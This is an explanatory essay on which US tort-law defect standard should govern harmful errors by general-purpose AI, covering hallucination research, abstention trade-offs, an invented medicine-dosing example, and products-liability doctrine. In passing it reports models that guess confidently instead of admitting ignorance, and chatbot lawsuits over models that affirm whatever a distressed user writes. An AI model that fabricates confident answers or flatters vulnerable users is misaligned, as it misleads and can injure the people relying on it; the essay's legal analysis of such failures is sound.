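# Which Legal Standard of Defect Should Govern Harmful Errors by General-Purpose AI

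## Why AI systems make harmful errors and what tort law asks about them

Tort law lets a person who has been harmed sue whoever is responsible and recover money. It applies to new technologies without waiting for a statute, and it now applies to general-purpose AI. These are systems built on a model trained on broad data and usable for many tasks, such as chatbots or software agents that carry out work on a computer. They sometimes produce outputs that hurt people, such as a wrong medicine dose. The developer, meaning the company that trains the model and releases it or uses it itself, can make such outputs rarer but has not found a way to eliminate them. Courts therefore have to decide which harmful outputs make the developer liable. That depends partly on how the errors arise and what it would take to prevent them, and partly on a few long-established legal concepts.

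### How a model comes to err

In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rules. If a pharmacy program multiplies a dose by ten, someone can in principle find the line of code responsible. In machine learning, the rules emerge from training, and no programmer writes them down. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch 2025) illustrates this with a spam filter. The developer supplies examples of spam and ordinary mail, and the filter learns from them how to sort new mail.

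A general-purpose model is a mathematical function whose behavior depends on a vast array of numbers called weights. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) describes how these weights are set. Engineers choose the model's overall structure and start with more or less random weights. A learning algorithm then gives the model a piece of text with the next word missing, compares the model's prediction with the real word, and adjusts the weights so that the next prediction will be slightly better. This first stage, called pretraining, uses much of the text on the internet and produces a base model, which predicts text and does little else. In the second stage, post-training, developers adjust the weights again, using examples of good answers and rewards for outputs that people or programs rate highly.

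When an AI system gives a wrong dose, there is no faulty line of code behind the error. The same weights also produced millions of correct answers. An engineer can measure how often the system errs on a given kind of question, and can often lower that rate, but cannot predict which answer will be wrong.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of why the error rate is not zero. Most of the paper's authors are researchers at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. They use "hallucination", the standard term in the field, for a plausible falsehood that a model outputs with apparent confidence. In their opening example, they asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if the date was known. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all of them wrong.

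Their argument goes by way of a simpler task. Take a pile of statements, half of them valid and half random errors, and sort them. Any language model can serve as the sorter, because it assigns a probability to every text: count a statement as valid if its probability lies above a certain threshold. Suppose the sorting goes badly, because nothing in the training data separates the true statements from the false ones. Then the model is putting too much probability on falsehoods or too little on truths, and since it generates text in proportion to those probabilities, some of what it generates will be false. The theorem puts a number on this:

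$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is the share of the model's outputs that are errors, and err<sub>iiv</sub> is the share of statements it misclassifies ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements among the plausible ones, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities are from the frequencies in its training text. With birthdays, each person has 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", so the middle term is about half a percent. A model that misclassifies 10% of birthday statements must therefore get at least roughly 19% minus δ of its birthday outputs wrong, and the usual pretraining objective pushes δ toward zero. This assumes error-free training text. Real text contains many errors, so Kalai and colleagues expect higher error rates.

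The bound matters most for arbitrary facts, which no pattern predicts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Capitals of countries appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong. Drug doses probably fall in between. The standard adult dose of a common painkiller is like a capital, but the adjustment for a rare drug in a patient with failing kidneys may be more like a birthday.

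Other errors have more ordinary causes, such as a model poorly suited to the task. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, because such models process text in chunks of several letters. A later, better model from the same company spells the word out before answering and counts reliably.

*When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo et al., 2026) argues that fabrication begins at a threshold that can be calculated, and is therefore a foreseeable result of the design. The calculation uses only one small component of a language model and four content types with hand-assigned values, so it is weak evidence about commercial systems. But errors are foreseeable even without it, because every developer knows before release that some answers will be wrong.

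### How many errors a developer can avoid

Kalai and colleagues argue that errors are not inevitable. Their bound applies to models whose probabilities match the training text, and no developer has to release such a model. A program that looks up a fixed list of questions in a database, does sums with a calculator and replies "I don't know" to everything else will never hallucinate. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the company's own summary of the research, also says that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain. It compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, declined to answer 1% of the questions and got 75% wrong. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, declined 52% and got 26% wrong. They got similar shares right, 24% and 22% respectively.

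Developers have had a reason to prefer models that guess. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers as simply right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". On such tests, a model that always guesses outscores an otherwise identical model that admits ignorance. The researchers propose stating a penalty for wrong answers in the test instructions. A right answer would earn one point, "I don't know" would earn none, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1−t) points, where t is the confidence the tester wants. At t = 0.9 the penalty is nine points, so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds 90%. Developers have to choose such a threshold, openly or by default, and may reasonably choose a higher one for medicine doses than for film trivia. A developer can't easily call an error unavoidable if it occurred because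 the threshold was too low for the subject.

Abstaining too often, however, makes a system less useful. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) notes that a system that abstains on every input never hallucinates, so the issue is how many questions it can still answer correctly. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of models' factual knowledge, two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, gave the same share of accurate responses (38.8%), but Llama abstained more and hallucinated on 30% of questions, against 59% for Gemma. Llama's extra abstentions seem to have reduced hallucination without reducing accuracy. But GPT-5-Mini declined half of all the questions, and a reference tool that declines that often will lose its users.

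A later version of the OpenAI work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), tested four leading models of late 2025. Each model answered 4,326 questions twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. The system abstained if they did not. For GPT-5, the published scores imply that wrong answers fell from 44% to 14% of the total, while right answers fell from 49% to 42%. A developer that installed this check would eliminate about two thirds of the errors and lose one in seven correct answers.

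Some errors would still get past the check, since a model can give the same wrong answer twice. Telling the model how heavily wrong answers are penalized does not help enough either. When the instructions set terms equivalent to losing three or nine points for each wrong answer, all four models, without the check, still answered so often that they would have scored better by never answering. Abstention works only to the extent that a model's confidence matches its accuracy, and in these tests the match was poor.

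"Inevitable" thus combines a technical idea and an economic one. A statistically inevitable error is a harmful output of a kind that will occur at some rate however careful the developer is, though no one can predict which output it will be. A residual error is one that remains after the developer has taken every precaution worth its cost; an avoidable error is one that such a precaution would have prevented. An engineer may know exactly how to prevent an error, but it is still residual if preventing it would cost more than the harm. That cost includes the value of the good answers that a stricter system withholds. The line between avoidable and residual errors therefore depends on the cost of prevention, and it moves as techniques get cheaper. It cannot be derived from the theorem, which treats a wrong birthday and a lethal dose alike, whereas a court has to consider the injuries that errors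 cause.

### What an injured person has to prove

Tort law in the United States is mostly common law, which judges develop case by case and which varies somewhat by state. Its most general claim is negligence, which makes people liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. The plaintiff, the person suing, has to prove four things.

Negligence first requires a duty, which is an obligation on the defendant to take care toward people in the plaintiff's position. A duty normally exists where someone's activity creates a foreseeable risk of bodily injury. For purely financial or emotional harm, Ramakrishnan points out, negligence law recognizes a duty only in narrow circumstances, which could leave the victim of a fraudulent AI sales agent with no claim. The plaintiff must also show breach, meaning that the defendant fell short of reasonable care, and causation, which normally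 means that the injury would not have happened had the defendant taken that care. Finally, the plaintiff must have suffered damage, an actual loss. With AI errors, most of the difficulty is in proving breach, because a wrong answer does not by itself show that the developer failed to do something a careful developer would have done.

Under strict liability, the plaintiff still has to prove causation and damage but not breach, so the defendant is liable however careful it was. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)*, a newsletter essay, gives the example of a neighbor's dog that slips through the fence and damages a car. Under strict liability, the neighbor has to pay for the repair no matter how good the fence was. For AI developers, the choice between negligence and strict liability matters most for residual errors, which are those that care would not have prevented.

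Products liability is a more specialized body of law that makes commercial sellers liable for harm from defective products. It sorts defects into three kinds.

- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's own design, such as a hairline crack in one bottle out of a million. Liability is strict: the care taken in the factory is no defense.
- A design defect is a flaw in the plan, shared by every unit made to that plan. Courts test designs mainly by what consumers expect or by weighing risks against benefits.
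- A warning defect is a failure to tell users about a risk or about how to use the product safely.

A language model's wrong answer is hard to classify as either a manufacturing defect or a design defect. Every user reaches the same weights, so no single copy is flawed the way a cracked bottle is, but nobody planned the answer either. Herbosch concedes that the line between manufacturing and design does not map neatly onto AI, and argues for treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. Ramakrishnan thinks that even egregious behavior by a model probably does not count as one. The classification matters because a manufacturing defect brings strict liability, while a design defect usually brings back an inquiry into what the developer could reasonably have done.

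Before choosing a defect standard, courts must decide whether software is a product or a service to which only negligence applies. Ramakrishnan writes that no state court has clearly settled this question, and concludes that ordinary negligence is the only tort liability that plainly covers AI developers today. He defends negligence, with amendments, while most scholars who have written on AI liability wanted something stricter or more specialized.

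American tort cases often go before a jury, and this shapes how the tests work. The judge rules on the law and ends the case unless the plaintiff has offered enough evidence on each element for a reasonable jury to find in her favor. If the case continues, lay people decide what happened and whether it amounted to "unreasonable" conduct or a "defective" design, terms the law does not define numerically. The prospect of a jury verdict also determines how much cases settle for before trial. Ramakrishnan therefore worries about the cost of proving breach against an AI developer, because a plaintiff who must first pay for expert evidence about the developer's precautions will settle for less or may not sue.

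Arguments about defect rely heavily on the Restatements, which are drafted by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, scholars and practicing lawyers founded in 1923. They set out common-law rules, either as the law stands or as a court might appropriately state it. Restatements are not law, but judges find them persuasive and sometimes adopt a Restatement's rule for their state, as the teaching site Open Casebook explains. Balganesh (2022) observes in *Relying on Restatements* that courts in every American jurisdiction cite them. The Second and Third Restatements both address products. Section 402A of the Second made strict products liability famous, and the Third redefined the categories of defect.

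No Restatement exists yet for AI. The American Law Institute announced a project on the subject in 2024 but chose to write Principles, which primarily address legislatures, agencies and private actors (American Law Institute, 2025). Mark Geistfeld, who is in charge of the drafting with fellow law professor Ramakrishnan, says the Institute chose this form because there were too few court decisions to restate. The project covers only bodily injury and property damage, according to the ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*.

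### An invented example: questions about medicine doses

The tests are easier to compare on one set of facts. The facts below are invented, with round numbers to keep the arithmetic simple.

An AI system answers 100 million questions a year about medicine doses. Each year, 20 of those answers lead to an injury that causes $1 million of harm. The developer could add a second model that checks every answer and blocks the doubtful ones. This checking model would prevent 15 of the 20 injuries and cost $11 million a year, including the value of the useful answers it would block by mistake. A further measure would prevent 4 of the remaining 5 injuries and cost another $12 million a year. Human advisers answer 50 million such questions a year, and their answers cause 25 injuries.

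| Who answers | Questions a year | Injuries a year | Injuries per 10 million questions | Yearly cost of precautions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI system alone | 100 million | 20 | 2 | none |
| AI system with checking model | 100 million | 5 | 0.5 | $11 million |
| AI system with checking model and further measure | 100 million | 1 | 0.1 | $23 million |
| Human advisers | 50 million | 25 | 5 | not part of the example |

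The checking model would prevent $15 million of harm for $11 million, so the 15 injuries it would stop are avoidable in the sense defined above. The further measure would cost $12 million and prevent only $4 million of harm, so the remaining five injuries are residual, even though the developer knows how to prevent four of them.

Real cases are messier than this example because a developer seldom knows its injury rate this exactly before release, and injuries do not all cost the same. The example also assumes that people ask the human advisers and the AI system the same mix of questions, which would be hard to establish. A patient who sues knows at the outset only that the answer was wrong and that she was hurt. Whether the checking model would have blocked that answer is a further question of fact, which the two sides could test by running the answer through the checker if the developer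 kept a copy.

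## How design-defect tests treat errors that cannot be eliminated

To win under products liability, the patient in the dosing example must show that the system was defective. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits, and courts usually decide that by comparing it with a feasible safer design. Both tests apply only to products, and the American Law Institute reports that a federal appeals court has placed one program outside the Third Restatement's definition of a product. Where AI counts as a product, the choice of test determines whether anyone pays for the five injuries a year that the checking model would not prevent.

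### What people expect of a system that warns it can be wrong

The consumer-expectations test goes back to section 402A of the Second Restatement (1965), which makes a commercial seller liable for physical harm from a product "in a defective condition unreasonably dangerous to the user or consumer". An official comment defines "unreasonably dangerous" as more dangerous than the ordinary buyer would contemplate, given what people generally know about the product. The seller is liable even if it was careful and even if the injured person bought nothing from it. The vast majority of states adopted the section, according to CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, an online casebook chapter.

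That definition does not include the cost of prevention. An error that buyers do not expect makes a product defective even if nobody could have prevented it, while one that they do expect does not, even if the developer could have prevented it for a dollar. If ordinary users believe that the dosing system is always right, all 20 injuries come from a defect, and so do the five that remain after the developer adds the checking model. If users believe that the system is sometimes wrong, perhaps none of the injuries come from a defect.

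Many chatbots display a notice that they can make mistakes. A user who has read the notice may still be astonished when a chatbot answers her question with a tenfold overdose, but her surprise probably would not be enough to prove a design defect. In *Harcourt v. Tesla, Inc.* (2026), a California Court of Appeal case, a woman left the key fob in her four-day-old car with the door open. Her two-year-old son climbed in, put the car in gear and drove it into her, breaking her leg and pelvis. She chose to rely on consumer expectations alone, arguing that people expect a car that a two-year-old cannot drive. The trial judge ended the case before the jury could decide it, and the Court of Appeal also ruled against her. The court accepted that people may have this expectation, but it reasoned that nearly every injury from a product is unexpected, so if surprise were enough, every product would have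 a design defect.

The court took this limit from the Supreme Court of California's *Soule v. General Motors Corp.* (1994), which reserved the consumer-expectations test for failures that violate minimum safety assumptions shared by ordinary users. A car that explodes at a stoplight violates them, as does one whose brakes fail on the way out of the dealership. But ordinary users don't know from everyday experience how a footwell should hold up when a front wheel tears loose in a collision. According to the California Court of Appeal, courts since *Soule* have applied the test to airbags, which one court called commonplace, but have refused to apply it to a rare side effect of a drug, because consumers know too little about how drugs work.

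Dosing errors would fall on both sides of this line. If someone asks for the maximum daily dose of a common painkiller and the system gives ten times the right amount, the case looks like the brake failure, because nobody needs an engineer to see that something went badly wrong. An error in adjusting a rare drug for a patient with failing kidneys looks more like the side effect, since few people have any settled belief about how often a chatbot gets that right. A court that followed California would therefore probably use the test for gross errors on simple questions and send the rest to risk-utility. Some victims of residual errors would recover, but recovery would depend on how shocking the error was, not on how hard it was to prevent.

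If expectations are the only test, a maker can also lower the standard by letting everyone know that its product is dangerous, and a well-known notice could be a complete defense. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co.* (1978), the Supreme Court of California refused to let the public's low opinion of a product reduce the maker's responsibility. It recalled that it had allowed a claim over a power mower with an unguarded hole, a danger that any buyer could see. A plaintiff in California can thus win by showing that a product fell below expectations, but a developer whose product meets them can still lose.

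A notice's effect on what users expect also depends on the purpose for which the developer offers the system. The court in *Barker* repeated an older remark that putting a product on the market implies that it will safely do the jobs for which it was built. If a developer promotes its chatbot for health questions but adds in small print that users should check the answers, it encourages two different expectations, and a jury would have to decide which one ordinary people hold.

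Bystanders are a harder problem because Section 402A refers to users and consumers, and in many dosing cases the person hurt is neither, as when a parent asks the question and a child takes the medicine. California at least protects such people, since the court in *Barker* wrote of designs that are unsafe to "consumers, users, or bystanders". But it is unclear whose expectations count. If the parent's do, a notice that the child never saw can defeat the child's claim, and a small child has no view about the reliability of chatbots that a court could use instead. A court might use the general public's expectations, but it would then have to invent a figure for people who have never used the product. Ramakrishnan lists the special focus on consumers' interests among the distortions that products liability would bring to AI. This objection is stronger for software agents, which act on people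 who never chose to deal with them.

Clune (2024) still defends the consumer-expectations test as necessary, arguing that products liability was meant to differ from negligence and that the Third Restatement loses the difference. Clune also objects that the Third Restatement lets judges decide cases by summary judgment, without a trial, so the jury never weighs the evidence. A California bus passenger once got her case to the jury without an expert, relying on her own testimony and photographs of a seat with nothing to hold on to. In an AI case, a patient who could do the same with a screenshot of the system recommending a tenfold overdose would not have to hire a machine-learning specialist.

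### Comparing the design with a safer one

The Third Restatement, published in 1998, moved design-defect cases to a risk-utility test. Under section 2(b), a design is defective when a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks and its omission makes the product "not reasonably safe". The alternative must be safer, feasible, affordable and available to the maker. FindLaw's *U.S. Product Liability Law Undergoes Revisions* explains that consumer expectations remain relevant to whether the maker should have adopted the alternative, but are no longer an independent test.

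Not all states have followed the Third Restatement, and Pennsylvania's Supreme Court declined to adopt it. Sharkey (2024) writes in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* that a strict requirement of an alternative design has not been widely adopted, though most courts now use some form of risk-utility test for designs.

California uses both tests, and *Barker* is the reason. Ray Barker was filling in for the regular operator of a high-lift loader, a kind of large forklift, on steeply sloping ground. The load of lumber seemed to tip, his coworkers shouted at him to jump, and a falling piece hit him as he scrambled away. His experts testified that the loader should have had outriggers (arms that steady a machine against the ground), a roll bar and seat belts. The maker's experts replied that belts would trap the operator in an emergency and that outriggers would turn the loader into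 a crane. The jury sided with the maker by ten votes to two. The Supreme Court of California reversed because of the instructions that the trial judge had given, and used the occasion to set out both tests. A plaintiff who cannot show that the loader disappointed ordinary expectations may still win if its risks outweigh its benefits. On that question the jury may consider, among other things:

- how serious the danger is
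- how likely it is to cause harm
- whether a safer design is technically feasible
- how much the safer design would cost
- what drawbacks it would have for the product and for consumers

For an AI system, the last item includes the good answers that a more cautious system would withhold.

*Barker* is best known for its rule that once the plaintiff shows that the design caused her injury, the maker must persuade the jury that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Merely producing some evidence is not enough. The court reasoned that strict products liability exists partly to spare injured people the difficulties of proving negligence, and that the relevant facts, such as the feasibility and cost of other designs, are mostly technical matters that the maker knows best.

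Those reasons apply at least as strongly to AI. The developer holds the test results, the records of earlier versions and the estimates of what each safeguard would cost. Section 2(b) requires the patient to propose a safer design and show that it was reasonable, while *Barker* requires the developer to explain why it did not use one. The two rules would often lead to the same verdict if the evidence were complete, but an individual patient will rarely have all of it.

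In the dosing example, a developer that leaves out the checking model loses under either rule, because the model prevents more harm than it costs. The human advisers' worse record does not help that developer, since a better design was available at a reasonable cost. The further measure costs more than the harm it would prevent, so a developer can reasonably leave it out. A design that has the checking model but lacks the further measure is therefore not defective. The system is worth having despite the five injuries a year that remain, and the people injured receive no compensation.

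This verdict depends on comparing one design with another. If a jury instead weighed the whole system's benefits against its risks, 100 million answers might well be worth more than $20 million of injuries, and the system would pass without any checking model. Green (2009) observes in *The Unappreciated Congruity of the Second and Third Torts Restatements on Design Defects* that nobody can assess a design's risks and utility without an alternative to compare it with. A plaintiff can also lose a good claim by choosing the wrong alternative. If she proposes the checking model and the further measure as a package, she is asking for $23 million of precautions to prevent $19 million of harm, and she loses even though the checking model alone would have prevented more harm than it cost.

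The plaintiff must also show that the missing precaution would probably have prevented her own injury. The checking model would have stopped 15 of the 20 errors, so statistically there is a 75% chance that it would have stopped the one that hurt her. Civil plaintiffs normally need to show only that causation is more likely than not. If the court accepts the statistic as proof, all 20 patients can recover, and the developer pays $20 million for omitting a checker that would have prevented $15 million of harm. If the parties instead run the stored answers through the checker, only the 15 patients whose errors it catches recover. If the checker would have caught only 8 of the 20 errors, the chance for each patient would be 40%, and none could prove causation by statistics alone.

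### What counts as an alternative design for a trained model

The alternative design for a loader is the same machine with outriggers, but a trained model has more varied alternatives, some far easier to prove than others.

Safeguards added around the model are the easiest alternative designs to describe and test. A plaintiff can propose a filter, a checking model or a rule that the system must refuse certain requests, and both sides can test it on the exchange that led to the injury. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* reports that plaintiffs in chatbot suits already propose safer designs such as hard refusals of self-harm content. It also describes complaints about models that affirm whatever a distressed user writes.

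A higher threshold for abstaining is almost as concrete. When Kalai and colleagues had GPT-5 abstain whenever its own answers conflicted, this removed about two thirds of the wrong answers and one in seven of the right ones. Those figures supply most of a risk-utility analysis, which also needs the harm done by the wrong answers and the value of the lost right ones. Both vary by subject. A threshold that is far too strict for film trivia might be justified for medicine, so a plaintiff would do best to propose it only for medical questions.

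An alternative design that relies on different training data or a different training method is much harder to prove. An expert may be able to show that more pharmacology texts lower the error rate on dose questions. But retraining changes the whole set of weights, and the new model will probably get some questions wrong that the old one got right. The court in *Barker* discussed a similar difficulty from an earlier case, in which a car's fuel tank exploded in a crash. Moving the tank might have prevented that explosion but created a greater risk in more common accidents. A jury could not judge the alternative design by that one accident, and it could not judge a retrained model by one wrong dose for the same reason.

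A plaintiff could also point to a rival's model, which at least proves that some developer could do better. But different models make different mistakes, so for almost any wrong answer a plaintiff could probably find a competitor whose system got it right. If that were enough, nearly every error would be a defect. It is fairer to compare error rates on a class of questions, such as doses for patients with kidney disease. Even then, the developer can reply that the rival's model costs more or is worse at programming. Developers of general-purpose systems can make that kind of reply in almost every case, so courts will have to decide how far good performance at one task can excuse bad performance at another. Courts could reasonably give the reply little weight when the developer could have handled medical questions separately and more strictly.

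Section 2 judges a product at the time of sale or distribution, which for a loader is a single day. A developer that runs its model on its own computers arguably distributes it anew with every answer. On that view, a checking model that becomes affordable in June counts as an alternative design from June onward, even if the system went on the market in January.

Critics have long complained that this balancing is negligence under another name. Green concedes that section 2(b) "reflects a negligence balancing". Rothstein and Coleman (2022), in *Differentiating Strict Products Liability's Cost-Benefit Analysis from Negligence*, disagree with the general charge and identify five possible standards that keep the balancing but are stricter than negligence. *Barker* already differs from negligence in one real respect, because a maker that took reasonable precautions is still liable if the jury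 finds the design unsafe in hindsight. Suppose the developer reasonably believed that the checking model would prevent only five injuries a year. Spending $11 million to avoid $5 million of harm would have seemed wasteful, so a jury applying negligence should excuse the developer. A jury applying hindsight knows that the true number was 15 and finds a defect. Hindsight does not help the last five patients, however, because the further measure would still cost three times what it saves.

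### Whether each error is itself a defect

Those five patients would be more likely to recover damages if the law treated every wrong answer as a manufacturing defect, because section 2(a) of the Third Restatement would then make the developer liable however careful it had been. A bottler knows that some bottles will burst but can't tell which, and pays for the injuries each one causes. The developer of the dosing system with its checking model is in much the same position, except that the system injures someone only once in 20 million answers.

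The reasons for strict liability apply fairly well to AI errors. Sharkey lists the reasons courts gave in the bottle cases: makers are in the best position to test for failures, they can spread losses through insurance or prices, and victims would struggle to prove carelessness on the assembly line. Paying for the five residual injuries would add five cents to the cost of each answer.

A departure from the intended design is hard to find because a wrong answer comes from exactly the weights the developer meant to release. *Software Defect Classes and No-fault Liability* (Turner and Richardson, 1999) discussed how to classify software defects before today's models existed.

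In *Ford Motor Co. v. Ledesma* (2007), reprinted in the CALI casebook, the Supreme Court of Texas held that a plaintiff alleging a manufacturing defect must show that the product deviated from the manufacturer's "specifications or planned output", not just that it failed. Tiburicio Ledesma's pickup, about three months old, lurched and hit two parked cars, and its rear axle assembly came apart. He said that the axle failure caused the crash, and Ford said that the crash caused the axle failure. A jury awarded him $215,380, but the court ordered a new trial because the trial judge had not told the jury to look for a deviation. Without that requirement, the court reasoned, a plaintiff might win on what was really a complaint about design without proving that a safer design existed. A lawyer for a poisoned patient would no doubt cite "planned output", since no developer plans for its system to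 output lethal doses, but the output in *Ledesma* was the truck itself.

Under the malfunction doctrine, many courts let a jury infer a defect from the way a product failed, without proof of a specific flaw. Section 3 of the Third Restatement allows this inference if the accident is of a kind that ordinarily results from a product defect and was not caused solely by something other than a defect present at the time of sale. A new car that catches fire while parked would meet both conditions, even if the fire destroyed the evidence.

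The Third Circuit's *Coates v. Ford Motor Company* (2026) shows the doctrine's limits. Millentine Coates testified that the airbags in her 2002 Ford Explorer went off for no reason on a clear day in 2016 and sent her into a hillside. The crash-sensing module had recorded nothing, and no one could explain why. The court refused to apply the doctrine because the car still existed. Her own expert had recommended taking the module apart, but nobody had done it. The court added that she would have lost anyway because the car was 14 years old and had gone through three owners and several repairs. The judges were predicting Virgin Islands law and acknowledged that courts elsewhere disagree about products that remain available for inspection.

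Age and wear would not weaken a patient's claim over a hosted chatbot, because model weights do not deteriorate and the developer keeps control of the model. The Third Circuit thought that inferring a defect in a used product was speculative because the product had left the maker's hands. It contrasted used products with the barrel of flour that fell from a merchant's warehouse window onto a passer-by in the nineteenth-century English case behind the doctrine. In this respect a hosted model is more like the barrel. Inspection is a bigger problem for the patient, because the model survives the accident intact. A court that followed *Coates* might therefore expect her to have it examined, at great expense and with little prospect of finding a faulty part. She could reply that a model on the developer's servers is not usefully available to her.

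Even a court that applied the malfunction doctrine generously would have to ask whether harmful answers ordinarily result from defects. In the dosing example without the checking model, they do, because 15 of the 20 harmful answers result from the lack of a worthwhile precaution. With the checking model in place, none of the remaining five results from a defect as section 2(b) defines it. The doctrine can fill gaps in the evidence of a defect, but it cannot make a residual error a defect unless the definition changes. Ramakrishnan proposes a similar rule within negligence, under which the jury would infer carelessness instead of a defect.

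### Geistfeld's "perfection tax"

Geistfeld, who leads the work on the AI principles, argues in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI* (July 2026) that the Third Restatement already turns residual errors into defects, though unintentionally. The ALI Adviser has a summary of the paper.

Geistfeld starts from the definition of a manufacturing defect as a departure from the intended design, and therefore from what the manufacturer manifestly intended. The drafters defined malfunctions the same way because nearly all malfunctions in physical goods come from manufacturing defects. This definition works for an airbag, which the maker intends to inflate when sensors register certain physical triggers. If it does so and the passenger is still hurt, the airbag has not departed from its intended design. Geistfeld argues that AI safety measures differ because developers typically write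 them as goals, such as "do not crash" or "filter harmful content". The intended design is then the safe outcome itself, so every crash and every harmful output departs from it, however careful the developer was and however unavoidable the failure. By adopting the safety measure, the developer becomes strictly liable for falling short of perfection, which Geistfeld calls a perfection tax.

The dosing example shows when such a tax would matter. Suppose the checking model's stated goal is to block wrong doses, and each of the five errors it misses counts as a malfunction. Suppose also that the parties can run old answers through the checker to find out which errors it would have caught. The developer's yearly bill for precautions and damages then depends on the rule as follows.

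| Rule | Without the checking model | With the checking model |
|---|---|---|
| Liability for omitting a worthwhile precaution | $15 million | $11 million |
| The same, plus liability for every failure of an installed safety measure | $15 million | $16 million |
| Liability for every harmful error | $20 million | $16 million |
| No liability for errors covered by a general warning | nothing | $11 million |

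Under the perfection tax, in the second row, the developer saves $1 million a year by leaving out a device that prevents 15 injuries. In the third row, it has a financial incentive to install the device, although it pays for the same five errors. Imposing strict liability only on developers that have installed a safety measure therefore discourages this precaution, while strict liability for residual errors does not do so by itself. A court worried about the perfection tax could remove it either by excusing the five errors or by making developers pay for all 20.

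Courts also might not read the Third Restatement this way. Section 2(a) refers to an intended *design*, and a court could hold that the intended design is the trained network, with an error rate that the developer measured and accepted before release. On that reading, a wrong answer is no more a departure from the intended design than an injury that occurs even though an airbag worked properly. A developer that announces that its filter blocks 75% of dangerous answers has hardly shown that it intended to block them all. Geistfeld's reading is more plausible where the goal is absolute, as with a car that must not hit pedestrians. His article describes a risk in the Restatement's wording, and developers could reduce that risk by stating accurately what their safety measures do.

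Geistfeld's own remedy is to return to section 402A, properly understood. He builds on Green, who disputes the common belief that section 402A covered only manufacturing defects. Green argues that its drafters gave little thought to kinds of defect. They borrowed the implied warranty from contract law and judged products by how they performed. A gun that fires when nobody has touched the trigger is defective, and no one has to find out why. Green adds that nobody expected section 402A to settle how much safety a maker should build in, such as whether cars should be built like tanks to prevent almost all of the 40,000 road deaths that the United States then had each year.

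Geistfeld draws on this history to derive what he calls a tort warranty, under which a product is defective if it malfunctions in a way that frustrates consumers' expectations. Unlike a contractual warranty, it binds the seller despite any disclaimer and protects victims who never dealt with the seller. The test is whether the safety measure performed more dangerously than consumers would expect, regardless of whether it departed from the developer's intentions. Consumers who have been adequately warned of the inherent dangers do not expect perfection. A harmful error is therefore not automatically a malfunction, which eliminates the perfection tax.

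The outcome then depends on what makes a warning adequate. A notice might tell users that about one answer in 20 million leads to an injury. If the system with the checking model performs at that rate, the five residual injuries are within what users expected, and the result is the same as under risk-utility. If the developer removes the checking model without telling users, injuries rise to one in five million answers, and the system is four times as dangerous as users had reason to expect. A warning this precise would work well, though the court would still have to decide which of the 20 victims to compensate.

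Chatbots usually carry a much vaguer notice, such as "The system can make mistakes", which is true whether there are five injuries a year, 20 or 2,000. If courts accepted this notice as adequate and applied no other test, the developer would owe nothing for any of these injuries and would save $11 million by omitting the checking model, as in the last row of the table. The rule against disclaimers offers only limited protection, because a developer barred from writing "we are not liable for wrong doses" can still write "doses may be wrong", which could have much the same effect on an injured patient.

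Geistfeld's wording offers a way to limit this, because he refers to warnings of *inherent* dangers. An error is not inherent in any useful sense if the checking model would have caught it for less than the harm it caused. But to apply that distinction, a court has to ask what the checking model would have cost and what it would have prevented, which is the risk-utility test. Informed expectations therefore work better as an addition to risk-utility than as a replacement. Under California's pair of tests, a warning might defeat a claim based on expectations, but the developer would still have to justify leaving out the checking model.

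Courts could also require notices to be specific. Developers can measure error rates by subject, and a user could act on a notice that doses for kidney patients are wrong far more often than standard adult doses. A notice to verify every dose elsewhere is mainly advice not to use the system for this purpose. A notice on the parent's screen is of little use to the child whose parent asked the question, and the tort warranty faces the same difficulty with bystanders as section 402A did.

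### Sharkey's case for products liability

Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, focuses more on who should bear the risk than on the exact definition of a defect. She argues that courts should treat AI systems as products when they are mass-produced and can cause widespread harm. She also argues that products liability has adapted to new technology before. Courts let injured drivers sue distant carmakers once cars became common, and they developed strict liability when mass production replaced handicrafts.

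Sharkey's preferred guide is the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. In the dosing example, that is clearly the developer, at least for the first 15 injuries. The checking model costs $11 million, while having every user spend one minute looking up the dose would cost about $33 million if their time is worth $20 an hour. The same reasoning can apply to developers whose models are built into other companies' products. Sharkey cites a Supreme Court case about a manufacturer of turbines to which others had added parts containing asbestos. The court held that the turbine maker could have a duty to warn because it was often better placed to do so than the makers of the parts. A developer that knows hospitals are building dosing tools on its model could be in a similar position.

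Sharkey also expects lawsuits to produce information. She draws an analogy to drug regulation, which she develops at greater length in *A Products Liability Framework for AI* (2024). Regulators review a drug before sale, but some risks appear only when a much larger and more varied population takes it. The threat of lawsuits gives the manufacturer a reason to keep looking for these risks and disclose them, and regulators can then act on the findings. She argues that an AI developer should likewise have to keep checking its model after release. If the system gets pediatric doses wrong in actual use, the developer should have to find out and respond.

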